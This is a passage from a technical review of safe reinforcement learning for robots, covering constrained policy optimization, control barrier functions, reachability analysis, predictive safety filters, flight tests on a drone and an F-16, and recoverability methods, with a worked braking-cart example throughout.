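In this formula, ε is an allowance for random sampling error, m is the number of parameters and L limits how quickly the gradient of V₁ can change. ζ and ζ′ account for systematic errors in the estimated cost and in each component of its gradient, respectively. More runs allow a smaller ε but do not remove the systematic errors. A designer who can calculate c can tighten the budget by c and satisfy the original constraint with the stated probability. If the first policy is over budget, its excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh at each update until V₁ is close to c.

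The number of runs that the theorem requires for each update grows with the number of parameters. For the squatting humanoid, the connections between the policy network's hidden layers alone have 163,840 parameters. If no component of a single run's gradient estimate exceeds 1, and we want ε = 0.1 and a 90% chance of success over roughly 6,000 updates, the theorem requires about 800 million runs per update. Mestres and colleagues used 4,096 simulated robots, each contributing about half a second of motion per update. Even 800 million runs with no systematic error would not be enough with their setting of α = 0.00002, because c would be at least 250 and the discounted cost can never exceed 100. They acknowledge this shortfall, and add that their step sizes also fail to meet the theorems' conditions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

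### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and the Crazyflie, a small drone. They gave each task its own limits.

| Task | Limits | Methods compared with RSGF-RL |
|---|---|---|
| G1 walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20° and pitch within 29° of upright, center of pressure inside the area spanned by the feet | PPO |
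| G1 squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | PPO with and without penalties, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian |
| G1 crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | PPO |
| Crazyflie flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | PPO with penalties |

They repeated each training with five random seeds and recorded the fraction of simulated runs that contained at least one violation. In walking, RSGF-RL had substantially fewer violations than PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. In squatting and crawling, it stayed within the height limits and PPO did not. These results are weak evidence for the method, because PPO was trained without a penalty for crossing the limits.

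The squatting task is the most informative comparison because all the methods used the same limit. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar performance. Only PPO with a well-chosen penalty matched it. The results appear as training curves without a table of final violation rates, and one task cannot establish a general ranking.

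The drone had to hover at a target that moved every five seconds while obstacles drifted around or flew towards it. PPO's reward included penalties for being too close to an obstacle or about to be, but the learned policy still sacrificed safety for a higher return. Larger penalties made training unstable. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and did the task about as well as PPO. Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer, but add that their method has no penalty weight and that its settings needed little tuning for the drone. However, α was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, so a designer can't simply reuse one robot's settings on another.

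The policies then ran on the physical G1 and Crazyflie without further training, and the drone dodged two approaching obstacles. These runs show that a policy trained this way can work on a real robot. Mestres and colleagues present them in pictures and videos but report no count of violations on the hardware, so we do not know how often the policies break their limits there.

### Rare disasters and physical robots

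If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a limit on expected cost becomes a limit on the probability of a violation at each step. This is one reply to the common objection that an average permits rare disasters. Kim and colleagues set most of these limits at 0.025. They consider a limit of zero, which would forbid violations altogether, difficult to satisfy when the policy and its surroundings are random. Gu and colleagues also warn that a limit of zero may lead to poor rewards.

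Kim and colleagues are among the few to have checked such limits on hardware. They recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo, a four-legged robot, walked outdoors. The average costs for joint angle, velocity and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. The limits still allow frequent violations. Each of the robot's twelve joints contributes a twelfth of the cost, so an average of 0.007 could mean that one joint was outside its permitted range 8% of the time. They checked only limits on quantities that the robot's sensors can measure directly, which excludes contact between its body and the ground.

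A chance constraint over the whole run addresses the objection more directly. RSGF-RL can handle one in theory, but the robot experiments used a converted cost instead. Without discounting, the humanoid's budget would keep the probability of a violation below 10% per run. Mestres and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which raises that limit to about 300%, so the budget doesn't guarantee any limit on the probability. Only the measured violation rates therefore indicate how often these policies fail.

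Other recent work applies constraints to more kinds of legged robots. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) reports simulation and hardware experiments in which its method made a six-legged robot's policy significantly safer, and the robot could still cross difficult terrain. Engineers could also adjust the constraints after training, which helped them adapt the policy to the physical robot. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses constraints in training Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for a walking robot designed to handle objects on the Moon.

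Huang and colleagues tested their energy limit on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. Over ten runs of ten seconds each, its motors used an average of 1.75 W, below the limit of 2.5 W. A policy trained with ordinary PPO used 3.9 W at a similar speed. The result shows that a physical humanoid can stay within a limit set in simulation, although this limit was on energy rather than safety.

When they added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance to the existing limits on energy and asymmetry, the simulated robot stayed up for a much shorter time, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. They suggest that a humanoid's small area of support leaves few motions that satisfy many constraints at once, and that the training network could not easily predict collisions from joint angles. But Kim and colleagues' policy for Atlas, a much larger humanoid,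 satisfied all eleven of its constraints in simulation, including one on self-collision and other unwanted contact.

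## The case for guaranteed invariance

A limit on expected cost allows some crashes, and many control theorists regard even one as unacceptable. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as extremely improbable only if it occurs at most about once per billion flight hours, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Engineers cannot establish so low a failure rate by testing alone, because 95% confidence would require about three billion failure-free hours. Control theorists therefore derive safety from a model of the robot and aim for Safety Level III.

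Engineers usually put the guarantee in a safety filter, which checks every command from the learned policy and changes any that could lead to a safety violation. The proof concerns only the filter and the system model, so it holds for any policy, including an untrained one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex policy does not make the filter harder to verify, and that engineers do not have to verify the filter again when they change the policy.

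### Invariant sets and safety filters

A filter needs a set of states in which the robot can always remain. A set S is robust control-invariant if every state x in S has an available command u such that

f(x, u, w) is in S for every disturbance w in W,

where W is the range of disturbances that the engineer assumes. Suppose that no state in S violates a constraint and the robot starts in S. Some command then keeps it in S for one more step, whatever the disturbance, and the same applies to the next state, so the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Without disturbances, the largest such set is the viability kernel. A robot that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time whatever it does, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions*.

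The states from which the cart can still stop before the wall, those with d ≥ v²/(2a), form an invariant set. The larger set of all states short of the wall is not invariant, because it includes the state 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, from which the cart cannot stop in time.

At every step, the filter takes the learned policy's command u_L and solves

minimize ‖u − u_L‖² subject to f(x, u, w) being in S for every w in W.

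If u_L keeps the robot in S, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the robot in S. Such a command always exists because S is invariant.

Finding the set S is the difficult part. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this perhaps the most fundamental challenge in safety-critical control. Systematic methods exist for finding S when a robot's commands are unlimited, but real brakes and motors have limits.

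### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside S, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A filter could keep the robot in S by never letting h fall, but the cart could then hardly approach the wall. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −βh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and β > 0 is the barrier gain. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly, while on the boundary it may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

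For many robots, ḣ depends linearly on the command. Finding the nearest permitted command is then a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, note that efficient methods can solve such programs in real time.

A suitable function for the cart is the distance that would be left in front of the wall after full braking:

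h = d − v²/(2a).

Let u be the cart's acceleration towards the wall, so that full braking is u = −a. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, which gives

ḣ = −v − vu/a.

Under full braking the two terms cancel and h stays constant, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall. Inserting ḣ into the barrier condition and solving for u gives

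u ≤ a(βh/v − 1).

With the cart 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and β = 1, h is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 m. The highest permitted command is 2 × (1.75/3 − 1), or about −0.83 m/s². If the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter replaces it with gentle braking. Raising the gain β to 2 would permit an acceleration of up to 0.33 m/s², so a higher gain makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. On the boundary, where h = 0, the filter requires full braking at any gain.

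The brakes can always meet this condition while h is at least zero, but a less careful choice of h would break the guarantee. Suppose an engineer requires the cart to stay at least one second's travel from the wall, with h = d − v × 1 s. When the cart is 5.5 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, h is positive, although the cart needs 6.25 m to stop. With a gain of 1, the condition then requires braking at 4.5 m/s², more than twice what the brakes can do. According to Massiani and colleagues, designing a valid barrier function is often as hard as designing an optimal controller.

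### Reachability as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of relying on an engineer to guess it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain the method as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the robot out of the unsafe states, and the disturbance, which tries to push it in. Let l(x) be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, such as the distance d for the cart. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can. In discrete time, an algorithm can compute it backwards from the last step N, starting with V_N = l:

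Vₖ(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) }.

If the values converge as the number of steps grows, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest robust control-invariant set that satisfies the constraints.

The analysis treats the disturbance as a player that moves second, knowing the command. Wind does not react to a drone's commands, but the guarantee has to cover the worst possible wind for each command. Bajcsy and Fisac describe this kind of game theory as the core framework for analyzing the safety of systems that combine humans and automation.

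Without disturbances, V equals the barrier function h for a cart moving towards the wall, because the cart is closest to the wall when it comes to rest. Now suppose slopes in the floor can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The worst slope reduces full braking to 1.5 m/s², so V = d − v²/3. At 4 m from the wall and 3 m/s, the margin drops from 1.75 m to 1 m.

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart and 10²⁴ for a drone with twelve variables. Some models split into smaller parts that an algorithm can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues report results of this kind for drone models with six and ten variables. They also describe neural networks that approximate V with less memory than a grid, though guarantees for these were available only in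 some cases.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks only the robot's current state, so it does not need to compute the whole safe set. It searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the learned policy's command, satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in a terminal safe set. The terminal set is a small invariant set that the engineer already knows, such as all states in which the cart stands still short of the wall. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) presents these filters as a way to use potentially unsafe learned controllers in safety-critical systems.

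Suppose the cart is 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s and the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The filter predicts that the cart will then be 3.70 m from the wall at 3.1 m/s. Full braking would stop it after another 2.40 m, so the plan is safe and the filter allows the acceleration, which the barrier function with a gain of 1 would have blocked. If the filter finds no safe plan for a later action, the cart follows the rest of the last accepted plan and stops.

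The terminal set makes the guarantee last beyond the end of the plan. Without one, a filter that plans only half a second ahead would accept the cart's state at 3 m and 4 m/s, even though the cart can no longer stop before the wall.

A predictive filter needs an accurate model and enough computing power to plan at every step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the plan gets longer. Brunke and colleagues describe a common remedy for bounded disturbances: the filter plans with tighter constraints, and a second controller keeps the robot inside a "tube" around the plan. The tighter constraints ensure that the whole tube is safe.

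Satisfying the constraints does not ensure that the robot completes its task. A filtered cart could roll back and forth in front of the wall forever without docking. Milios and colleagues therefore add stability conditions to the filter and demonstrate them on a driver assistance system that must follow a reference path.

### Tests in flight

Two sets of flight tests show what filters can do on physical machines, but only the older one involved a learned controller. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) used reachability to protect a drone that learned to control its altitude during flight. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and the drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The filter passes the learned policy's commands through unchanged while V is positive.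 Otherwise it applies the safest command, which leaves more margin for model errors than the safe command closest to the policy's own.

The drone started in mid-air with all the policy's parameters at zero, so it immediately fell. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the fall close to the floor. After about 40 seconds the learned policy could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed its target altitude.

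Singletary and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, in September 2024. They describe the test as the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the pilot as a multiple of normal gravity).

Guardrails repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state and uses the smallest margin during the turn as its barrier function. Such *Backup Set* methods extend a small known safe set by simulating a backup maneuver, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of these filters by where they leave the original command unchanged. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the turn command instead of solving a quadratic program, and the share of the turn command rises to 100%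 at the boundary of the safe set. If our cart mixed in full braking with a share of e⁻ʰ, with h in metres, the share would be 17% at h = 1.75 m, and a request for 1 m/s² would become 0.48 m/s².

| Test | Filtered controller | Trials | Interventions | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with an untrained policy | Learned in flight | 1 flight | Frequent at first, later only in fast descents | None |
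| Drone near a fan, with a model check | Learned in flight | 1 flight | Whenever the drone approached the fan's airflow | None |
| Drone near a fan, without the check | Learned in flight | 1 flight | Did not prevent collisions | Repeated ground strikes |
| F-16 | Human pilot | 14 test points in 5 flights | Increasing as the jet neared its limits | Load limits exceeded by fractions of a g |

Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, even though the jet slightly exceeded its load limits. Guardrails kept the commanded load within those limits, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than its model. The jet stayed within its altitude and position limits. In one test, the pilot ended the experiment by disengaging the filter after it had begun to steer the jet away from both limits.

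The theory behind Guardrails applies equally to a human pilot and a learned policy. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network could send faster or more unusual sequences of commands. The F-16 flights are therefore good evidence that the filter works on a complex machine, but weaker evidence about how well it would work with a learned controller.

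### Disturbances outside the assumed range

The most common objection to guaranteed invariance is that nobody can verify the bounds on disturbances before the robot operates. If an engineer assumes a wide range of disturbances, the safe set shrinks and may become empty. With too narrow a range, the invariance theorem may not apply to the robot, because actual disturbances can exceed the assumed bounds.

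A drone experiment by Fisac and colleagues illustrates this problem. They allowed for unexpected accelerations of up to 2 m/s², which amply covered the model's errors in still air. When they switched on a fan near the floor, the drone without a model check hit the ground several times despite its filter.

They addressed this by comparing the model with the drone's motion during flight. A Gaussian process fitted to the measured errors estimated the probability that the disturbance was still within its assumed range. When that probability fell too low, the filter took over even if the drone was well inside the computed safe set, and the drone retreated from the airflow.

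In another flight, the drone also used its measurements to recompute the safe set. The first update, after ten seconds of data, produced a set that was too large. The check detected the poor model and kept the drone away from the ground until a second update corrected it. The version of the check run on the drone guarantees safety only locally. Fisac and colleagues call it a best-effort approach for when computing power is limited.

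They also proved that the assumed bounds need not be correct everywhere. Every set of states with V at or above some nonnegative level is robust control-invariant, so the bounds only have to hold on the boundary of one such set. For example, suppose the last metre of floor before the wall is slippery and the cart's model ignores this. All states with h = 1 m are at least 1 m from the wall, on dry floor, so a filter that brakes fully as soon as h falls to 1 m stops the cart before the slippery part.

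### When no command is good enough

Limits on commands can leave the filter's optimization problem without a solution. In the cart's irrecoverable state at 3 m and 4 m/s, h is −1 m, and a barrier condition with a gain of 1 requires braking at 2.5 m/s², but the brakes provide only 2 m/s². An unexpected disturbance or an invalid barrier function can bring a robot into such a state. Many filters then add a slack variable that allows the condition to be violated, so the hard guarantee no longer holds.

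Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, show how often a filter that looks only one step ahead can fail. They simulated a robot that can push forwards and turn but cannot move sideways. When the robot had to circle inside a square, the filter prevented all violations. When it had to run along a corridor, it could avoid a wall only by turning first and then pushing. In that task, the filter needed slack in 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes contained a violation, compared with 16% for a Lagrangian method without a filter. Larger safety margins did not help because they only required more slack. A filter that plans several steps ahead could in principle find the turn.

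A simple check proposed for use before training divides the largest change that the commands can make to the barrier function in one step by the safety margin. The median ratio was 0.91 for the corridor and 1.38 for the square. A ratio below 2 triggers a warning, so the check would have flagged both, but the warning for the square would have been a false alarm.

Command limits also magnify the effects of model errors. The simulated three-dimensional drone could vary its thrust by only 10% around the amount needed to hover. Making it 5% heavier used up half that reserve, and the drone then violated its altitude limit in every episode. Replacing the learned model in the filter with the simulator's own equations for the original drone made no difference. Policies trained with an ordinary penalty violated the limit less often, in 65% and 73% of episodes in the two tasks.

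### The cost of caution

Critics also complain that filters sacrifice performance. On the F-16, Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the filter more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

Invariance does not require a filter to be conservative, because a robot inside the largest invariant set can execute any command as long as the filter takes over at the boundary. Engineers make filters conservative because they can often compute only part of that set, because they allow for disturbances that may never occur, or because they want the filter to intervene more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that explicitly computed sets can be much smaller than the largest possible one.

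In theory, a penalty in the reward can achieve the same invariance without a filter. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems and under mild assumptions, any finite failure penalty above some threshold makes the optimal policy safe and at least as rewarding as any other safe policy. However, the proof applies to an exactly optimal policy, and reinforcement learning usually finds only an approximate one. Computing the required penalty is often impossible, and choosing a very large one can make learning harder. A filter's guarantee does not depend on how well training went.

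### Learning the barrier or the model

Writing a barrier function by hand requires expert knowledge, so researchers have tried to learn such functions from data. Guerrier and colleagues review methods that do this, including some that learn from expert demonstrations. But the barrier condition has to hold at every state in the safe set, and the training data contains only some of those states. Even a small region where the condition fails may let the robot leave the safe set. Neural network verifiers can rule out such regions for some systems.

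Kushwaha and Biron kept the barrier functions simple and learned the dynamics model instead. A Koopman model supplements the robot's state with further quantities calculated from it, so that linear equations can approximate nonlinear motion. Their filter requires

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state) + ρ,

where η lies between 0 and 1 and ρ is a safety margin. If the model overestimates the next value of h by no more than ρ, the true value is at least (1 − η)h, and a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 stays safe.

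The usual way to choose ρ is to measure the model's errors on data not used to fit it and take a value that covers about 95% of them. This worked for the policy that had collected the data but failed for newly trained policies. Coverage fell as low as 3% on the drones and to 0.2% on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Coverage tended to be worse the more a policy's commands differed from the original policy's.

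Kushwaha and Biron traced this failure to how they had collected the data. The original policy's commands depended almost entirely on the robot's state, with only a little random noise. If a cart always brakes the same way at the same place, you can't tell from its data whether it slows down because of the brakes or because the floor is rough there. One drone model predicted the original policy's flights well, but its estimate of a motor's effect had the wrong sign.

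Adding much more noise to the commands during data collection raised the typical coverage for trained drone policies to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margin with data from the new policy, without improving the model, also restored coverage. But the margins grew five to thirteen times larger and used up much of the drones' ability to correct their altitude. A larger margin is therefore a poor substitute for a model that predicts the effect of the commands correctly.

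### Certifying the filtered policy

Even an accurate 95% margin for each step would say little about a whole run. Extending it with the union bound would have required more calibration data than Kushwaha and Biron had, and the margin would have had to be infinite. They tested the complete system of policy, filter and robot instead:

1. Before testing, choose an acceptable risk of 5% per episode, a 5% chance of wrongly approving a controller, and a list of margins to try in a fixed order.
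2. Run 300 new episodes with the first margin. It passes if at most eight of them contain a violation.
3. Continue with new episodes for each further margin until one fails, and use the last margin that passed.

The probability that this procedure approves a controller with a true risk above 5% is at most 5%, however wrong the learned model is. The test episodes only need to be independent and come from the same conditions as later use. The certificate belongs to Safety Level II because it limits the probability of a violation over a whole run. The barrier function still guides the robot, but the guarantee now comes from testing rather than from the proof of invariance.

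Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate. In 200 further episodes per policy, no certified policy had violations in more than 4% of episodes. For the two running robots, only 6 of 20 policies would have passed with their original margins, while all 20 passed at some margin in the list. For one of these robots, a simulated walker with a speed limit, safety reduced the reward. The average for policies trained with one of the two learning algorithms fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the certified policies moved slowly.

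The same test works for policies without a filter. Of 120 policies trained by other methods, 78 passed as they were, and 114 passed after the researchers added a filter. The filter helped mainly by providing a margin that they could adjust until the policy was safe enough.

All these results come from simulation, and a certificate no longer holds once the policy or its operating conditions change. Certifying smaller risks also takes much more testing. Certifying a risk of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation, so this approach cannot replace a proof where failures must be extremely rare.

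A filter enforces only the constraints engineers build into it. In normal conditions, the filtered policies in the two tasks with a three-dimensional drone never violated a constraint that had a barrier function. But they exceeded other limits, such as those on speed and angle, in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps. When Kushwaha and Biron added a Lagrange multiplier for the full set of constraints during training, these violations fell to 0.0% and the constraints with barrier functions still held. The reward then matched that of a Lagrangian method without a filter.

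## The case for recoverability

Other researchers judge a robot's safety by whether it can get back from wherever it goes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then puts it down. Until the pilot is more skilled, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely if shut off. Similarly, skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift.

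### The probability of return

A Markov decision process is ergodic if the robot can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Many exploration algorithms reward a robot for visiting unfamiliar states, and the proofs that these algorithms learn efficiently assume ergodicity. Most physical systems are not ergodic. A helicopter cannot repair itself after a crash, and if our cart breaks when it hits the wall, no policy will bring it back to its starting point.

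Moldovan and Abbeel do not require a certain return, because there is nearly always some small chance of a fatal run of bad luck. Suppose that a robot leaves its home state x₀ under an exploration policy, and that an operator recalls it at a random step T. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π such that

Pr[ the robot reaches x₀ from x_T under π ] ≥ δ.

Here δ is the required probability of success, such as 0.98. This probability accounts for both random motion and uncertainty about the dynamics. The algorithm represents that uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the environment.

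Three simpler definitions fail. The first averages over the possible versions of the environment. Suppose the cart can roll down a ramp, and its motor is equally likely to be strong enough to climb back or too weak. Averaging the two versions gives a cart that succeeds in half of its attempts, and so would always get back if it kept trying, but the real cart has only a 50% chance of ever getting back. The second definition requires that a way home exist in every version of the environment, but the robot may not know which way to take. The third labels each state as safe or unsafe, which ignores how risk accumulates. Crossing a bridge once may be acceptable if it has a small chance of collapsing each time, but a robot that keeps crossing it forever will eventually fall.

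### A bound that a computer can calculate

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this using 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. Their construction resembles a row of rooms, one for each condition, with three doors from each room to the next. A door opens only if its alternative is true, and one variable can control doors in many rooms. The robot is at one end, its home is at the other, and every assignment is equally likely. The robot has some chance of getting home exactly when the conditions have a solution, so a fast method for deciding whether return is possible would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

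They therefore replace the probability of return with a lower bound. The algorithm averages all versions of the environment into one, and makes up for the error by adding a negative correction to the value of each uncertain step:

σ(x, u) = Σ E[ min(0, P − E[P]) ], summed over the possible next states,

where P is the uncertain probability of moving to a particular next state. For a ramp that the cart can climb with probability q, σ is −2q(1 − q). If q is 0.8, the correction is −0.32, and the bound v at the foot of the ramp satisfies

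v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance of return is 0.8, so the method doubles the risk of being stranded from 20% to 40%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their own example.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find the return policy with the highest bound v for every state.
2. Find the exploration policy that collects the largest exploration bonus while keeping the overall bound at or above δ.
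3. Execute one command, observe the surroundings and update the belief.

The second step is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which linear programming can solve efficiently. The algorithm treats the robot's current position as home whenever it replans, so δ applies to each plan, and the risk over a whole mission can be larger.

### A rover on Martian terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in simulation with satellite elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it could not leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map over 15,000 steps.

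| Required probability of return | Reduction in map entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no return requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much. A rover that had to return with probability 0.98 in the averaged environment, without the correction, did as badly as the one with no requirement. The safety constraint also increased the share of the map the robot explored in smaller random grid worlds.

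These results show that caution can help exploration where a robot is liable to get stuck. They are weaker evidence about physical rovers, because the simulation's only uncertainty was terrain height. A real rover can also slip or break a wheel on ground it has mapped perfectly.

### Return to the start, return to a safe set, and staying safe

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require a way back to a set of safe states. Their robot knows its dynamics, which are deterministic, but not which states satisfy the constraint. It may visit a new state only if

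- the state satisfies the constraint with high confidence,
- the robot can reach it from the current safe set, and
- the robot can return from it to that set through states that also satisfy the constraint.

The algorithm predicts the first property from measurements at nearby states. To check the last one, it starts with the safe set and adds every acceptable state from which a single command leads into the set. It repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. This takes much less computation than solving Moldovan and Abbeel's linear program at every step.

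We can do the calculation by hand for a cart that chooses a new command once a second. Let the safe set contain all states in which the cart is stopped short of the wall. One second of full braking stops a cart moving at 2 m/s within 1 m, so the first pass adds states at that speed at least 1 m from the wall. The second pass adds states at 4 m/s at least 4 m from the wall, since a second of braking covers 3 m and leaves the cart moving at 2 m/s with at least 1 m left. No pass adds the state at 4 m/s and 3 m from the wall, because the cart needs 4 m to stop.

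*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) extends the requirement to unknown, random dynamics. A state and command are safe if some policy leads back to the initial safe set with probability 1 and without any dangerous steps. This excludes what the paper calls "safe islands", regions where the robot could stay without danger but which it could not safely leave. A safe island is a control-invariant set, so control invariance alone does not guarantee that the robot can return.

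The table separates these notions. The designated safe set contains the states in which the robot is undamaged and stationary and, if it has feet, standing on them.

| Situation | Violation now? | Can it return to the start? | Can it reach the safe set? | Can it avoid all later violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, which will break on impact | No | No | No | No |
| Cart at the foot of a ramp it cannot climb | No | No | Yes | Yes |
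| Legged robot that has fallen but can get up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has got up |

Neither recoverability nor constraint satisfaction implies the other. The cart 3 m from the wall satisfies its constraint but can no longer recover, while the legged robot violates a limit on its body height and recovers. Moldovan and Abbeel's formula permits the fall because it requires only that the robot get home. Turchetta and colleagues also require every state on the way back to satisfy the constraint, which rules out the fall.

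Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, objects that many irreversible changes are harmless or even welcome, such as mixing cream into coffee, and defines recoverability by reward. Let g(x) be the highest long-run average reward that any policy can earn from state x. An environment is recoverable if

max g(x) − min g(x) = 0,

where both the maximum and the minimum are over all states. An irrecoverable environment contains at least one state from which the robot can never again earn as much as it could elsewhere. A cart that breaks on the wall and can no longer dock is in such a state. A cart with a scratched bumper is not, if it docks as well as before.

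### A safety critic and a recovery policy

All of these definitions need a model or a finite list of states, which is hard to provide for a robot that sees through a camera. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies instead. The task policy maximizes reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation seems likely. A neural network called a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

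Q(xₖ, uₖ) = cₖ + (1 − cₖ) γ E[ Q(xₖ₊₁, uₖ₊₁) ],

where cₖ is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The method works as follows:

1. Before the robot learns its task, engineers collect examples of violations under controlled conditions. The algorithm trains the critic and the recovery policy on them.
2. At each step, the task policy proposes a command and the critic estimates its risk.
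3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot executes the recovery policy's command instead.
4. The algorithm updates the critic and both policies. It trains the task policy as if the command it proposed had caused the outcome, even if the recovery policy intervened.

Without the relabelling in step 4, the task policy rarely succeeded. Training beforehand on examples of violations was also critical, while updating the critic and recovery policy during the task mattered much less.

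A discount factor below 1 can make an unavoidable crash look unlikely. Our cart, 3 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, hits it after one second even under full braking. A perfectly accurate critic would give this state a value of 100% at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.95 and 50 commands per second, the value is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With a threshold of 10%, the task policy would stay in control.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a delicate, cable-driven surgical arm. Using images from an overhead camera, the arm had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. They trained each method three times. The method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. Three runs on one task are weak evidence, but the arm did learn from images without a hand-written dynamics model.

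*Agile But Safe* (2024) applies a similar idea to fast legged robots. An agile policy steers the robot towards a goal, and a network trained on the policy's past runs predicts whether the robot will get there without a collision. If the network predicts a failure, a recovery policy takes over. The network predicts outcomes only for this agile policy, which is easier to learn than the best outcome any policy could achieve. However, engineers have to retrain the network if they change the policy.

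Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, take a manipulation policy learned from demonstrations and improve it on the physical robot, while trying to avoid failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. For each task, a person spends 30 to 60 minutes guiding the robot through successes, failures and escapes from near-failures. The failures help train a world model, a network that predicts what happens over the next few steps, and the escapes train a recovery policy. Both then stay fixed while the task policy learns.

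On a Franka arm, adding a recovery policy to the learning algorithm reduced failures during training by an average of 73.1%. The three tasks were pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a flower that an operator moved, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Each training session lasted 50 episodes. In simulation, replacing the method's world model with the safety critic from *Recovery RL* increased failures in all four tasks, by 92% in the one with a rolling ball.

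### Trusted backup controllers

A recovery policy does not have to be learned. The Simplex architecture combines an unverified advanced controller with a certified backup controller, and a monitor switches to the backup when it predicts a loss of safety. For the cart, the backup can be full braking. If the learned policy lets the cart coast at 4 m/s from 4.5 m away from the wall, the monitor lets it coast for the first tenth of a second. Another tenth would leave too little room to stop, so the monitor switches to full braking and the cart stops 10 cm short of the wall. The Guardrails system on the F-16 worked the same way, with a level turn as its backup.

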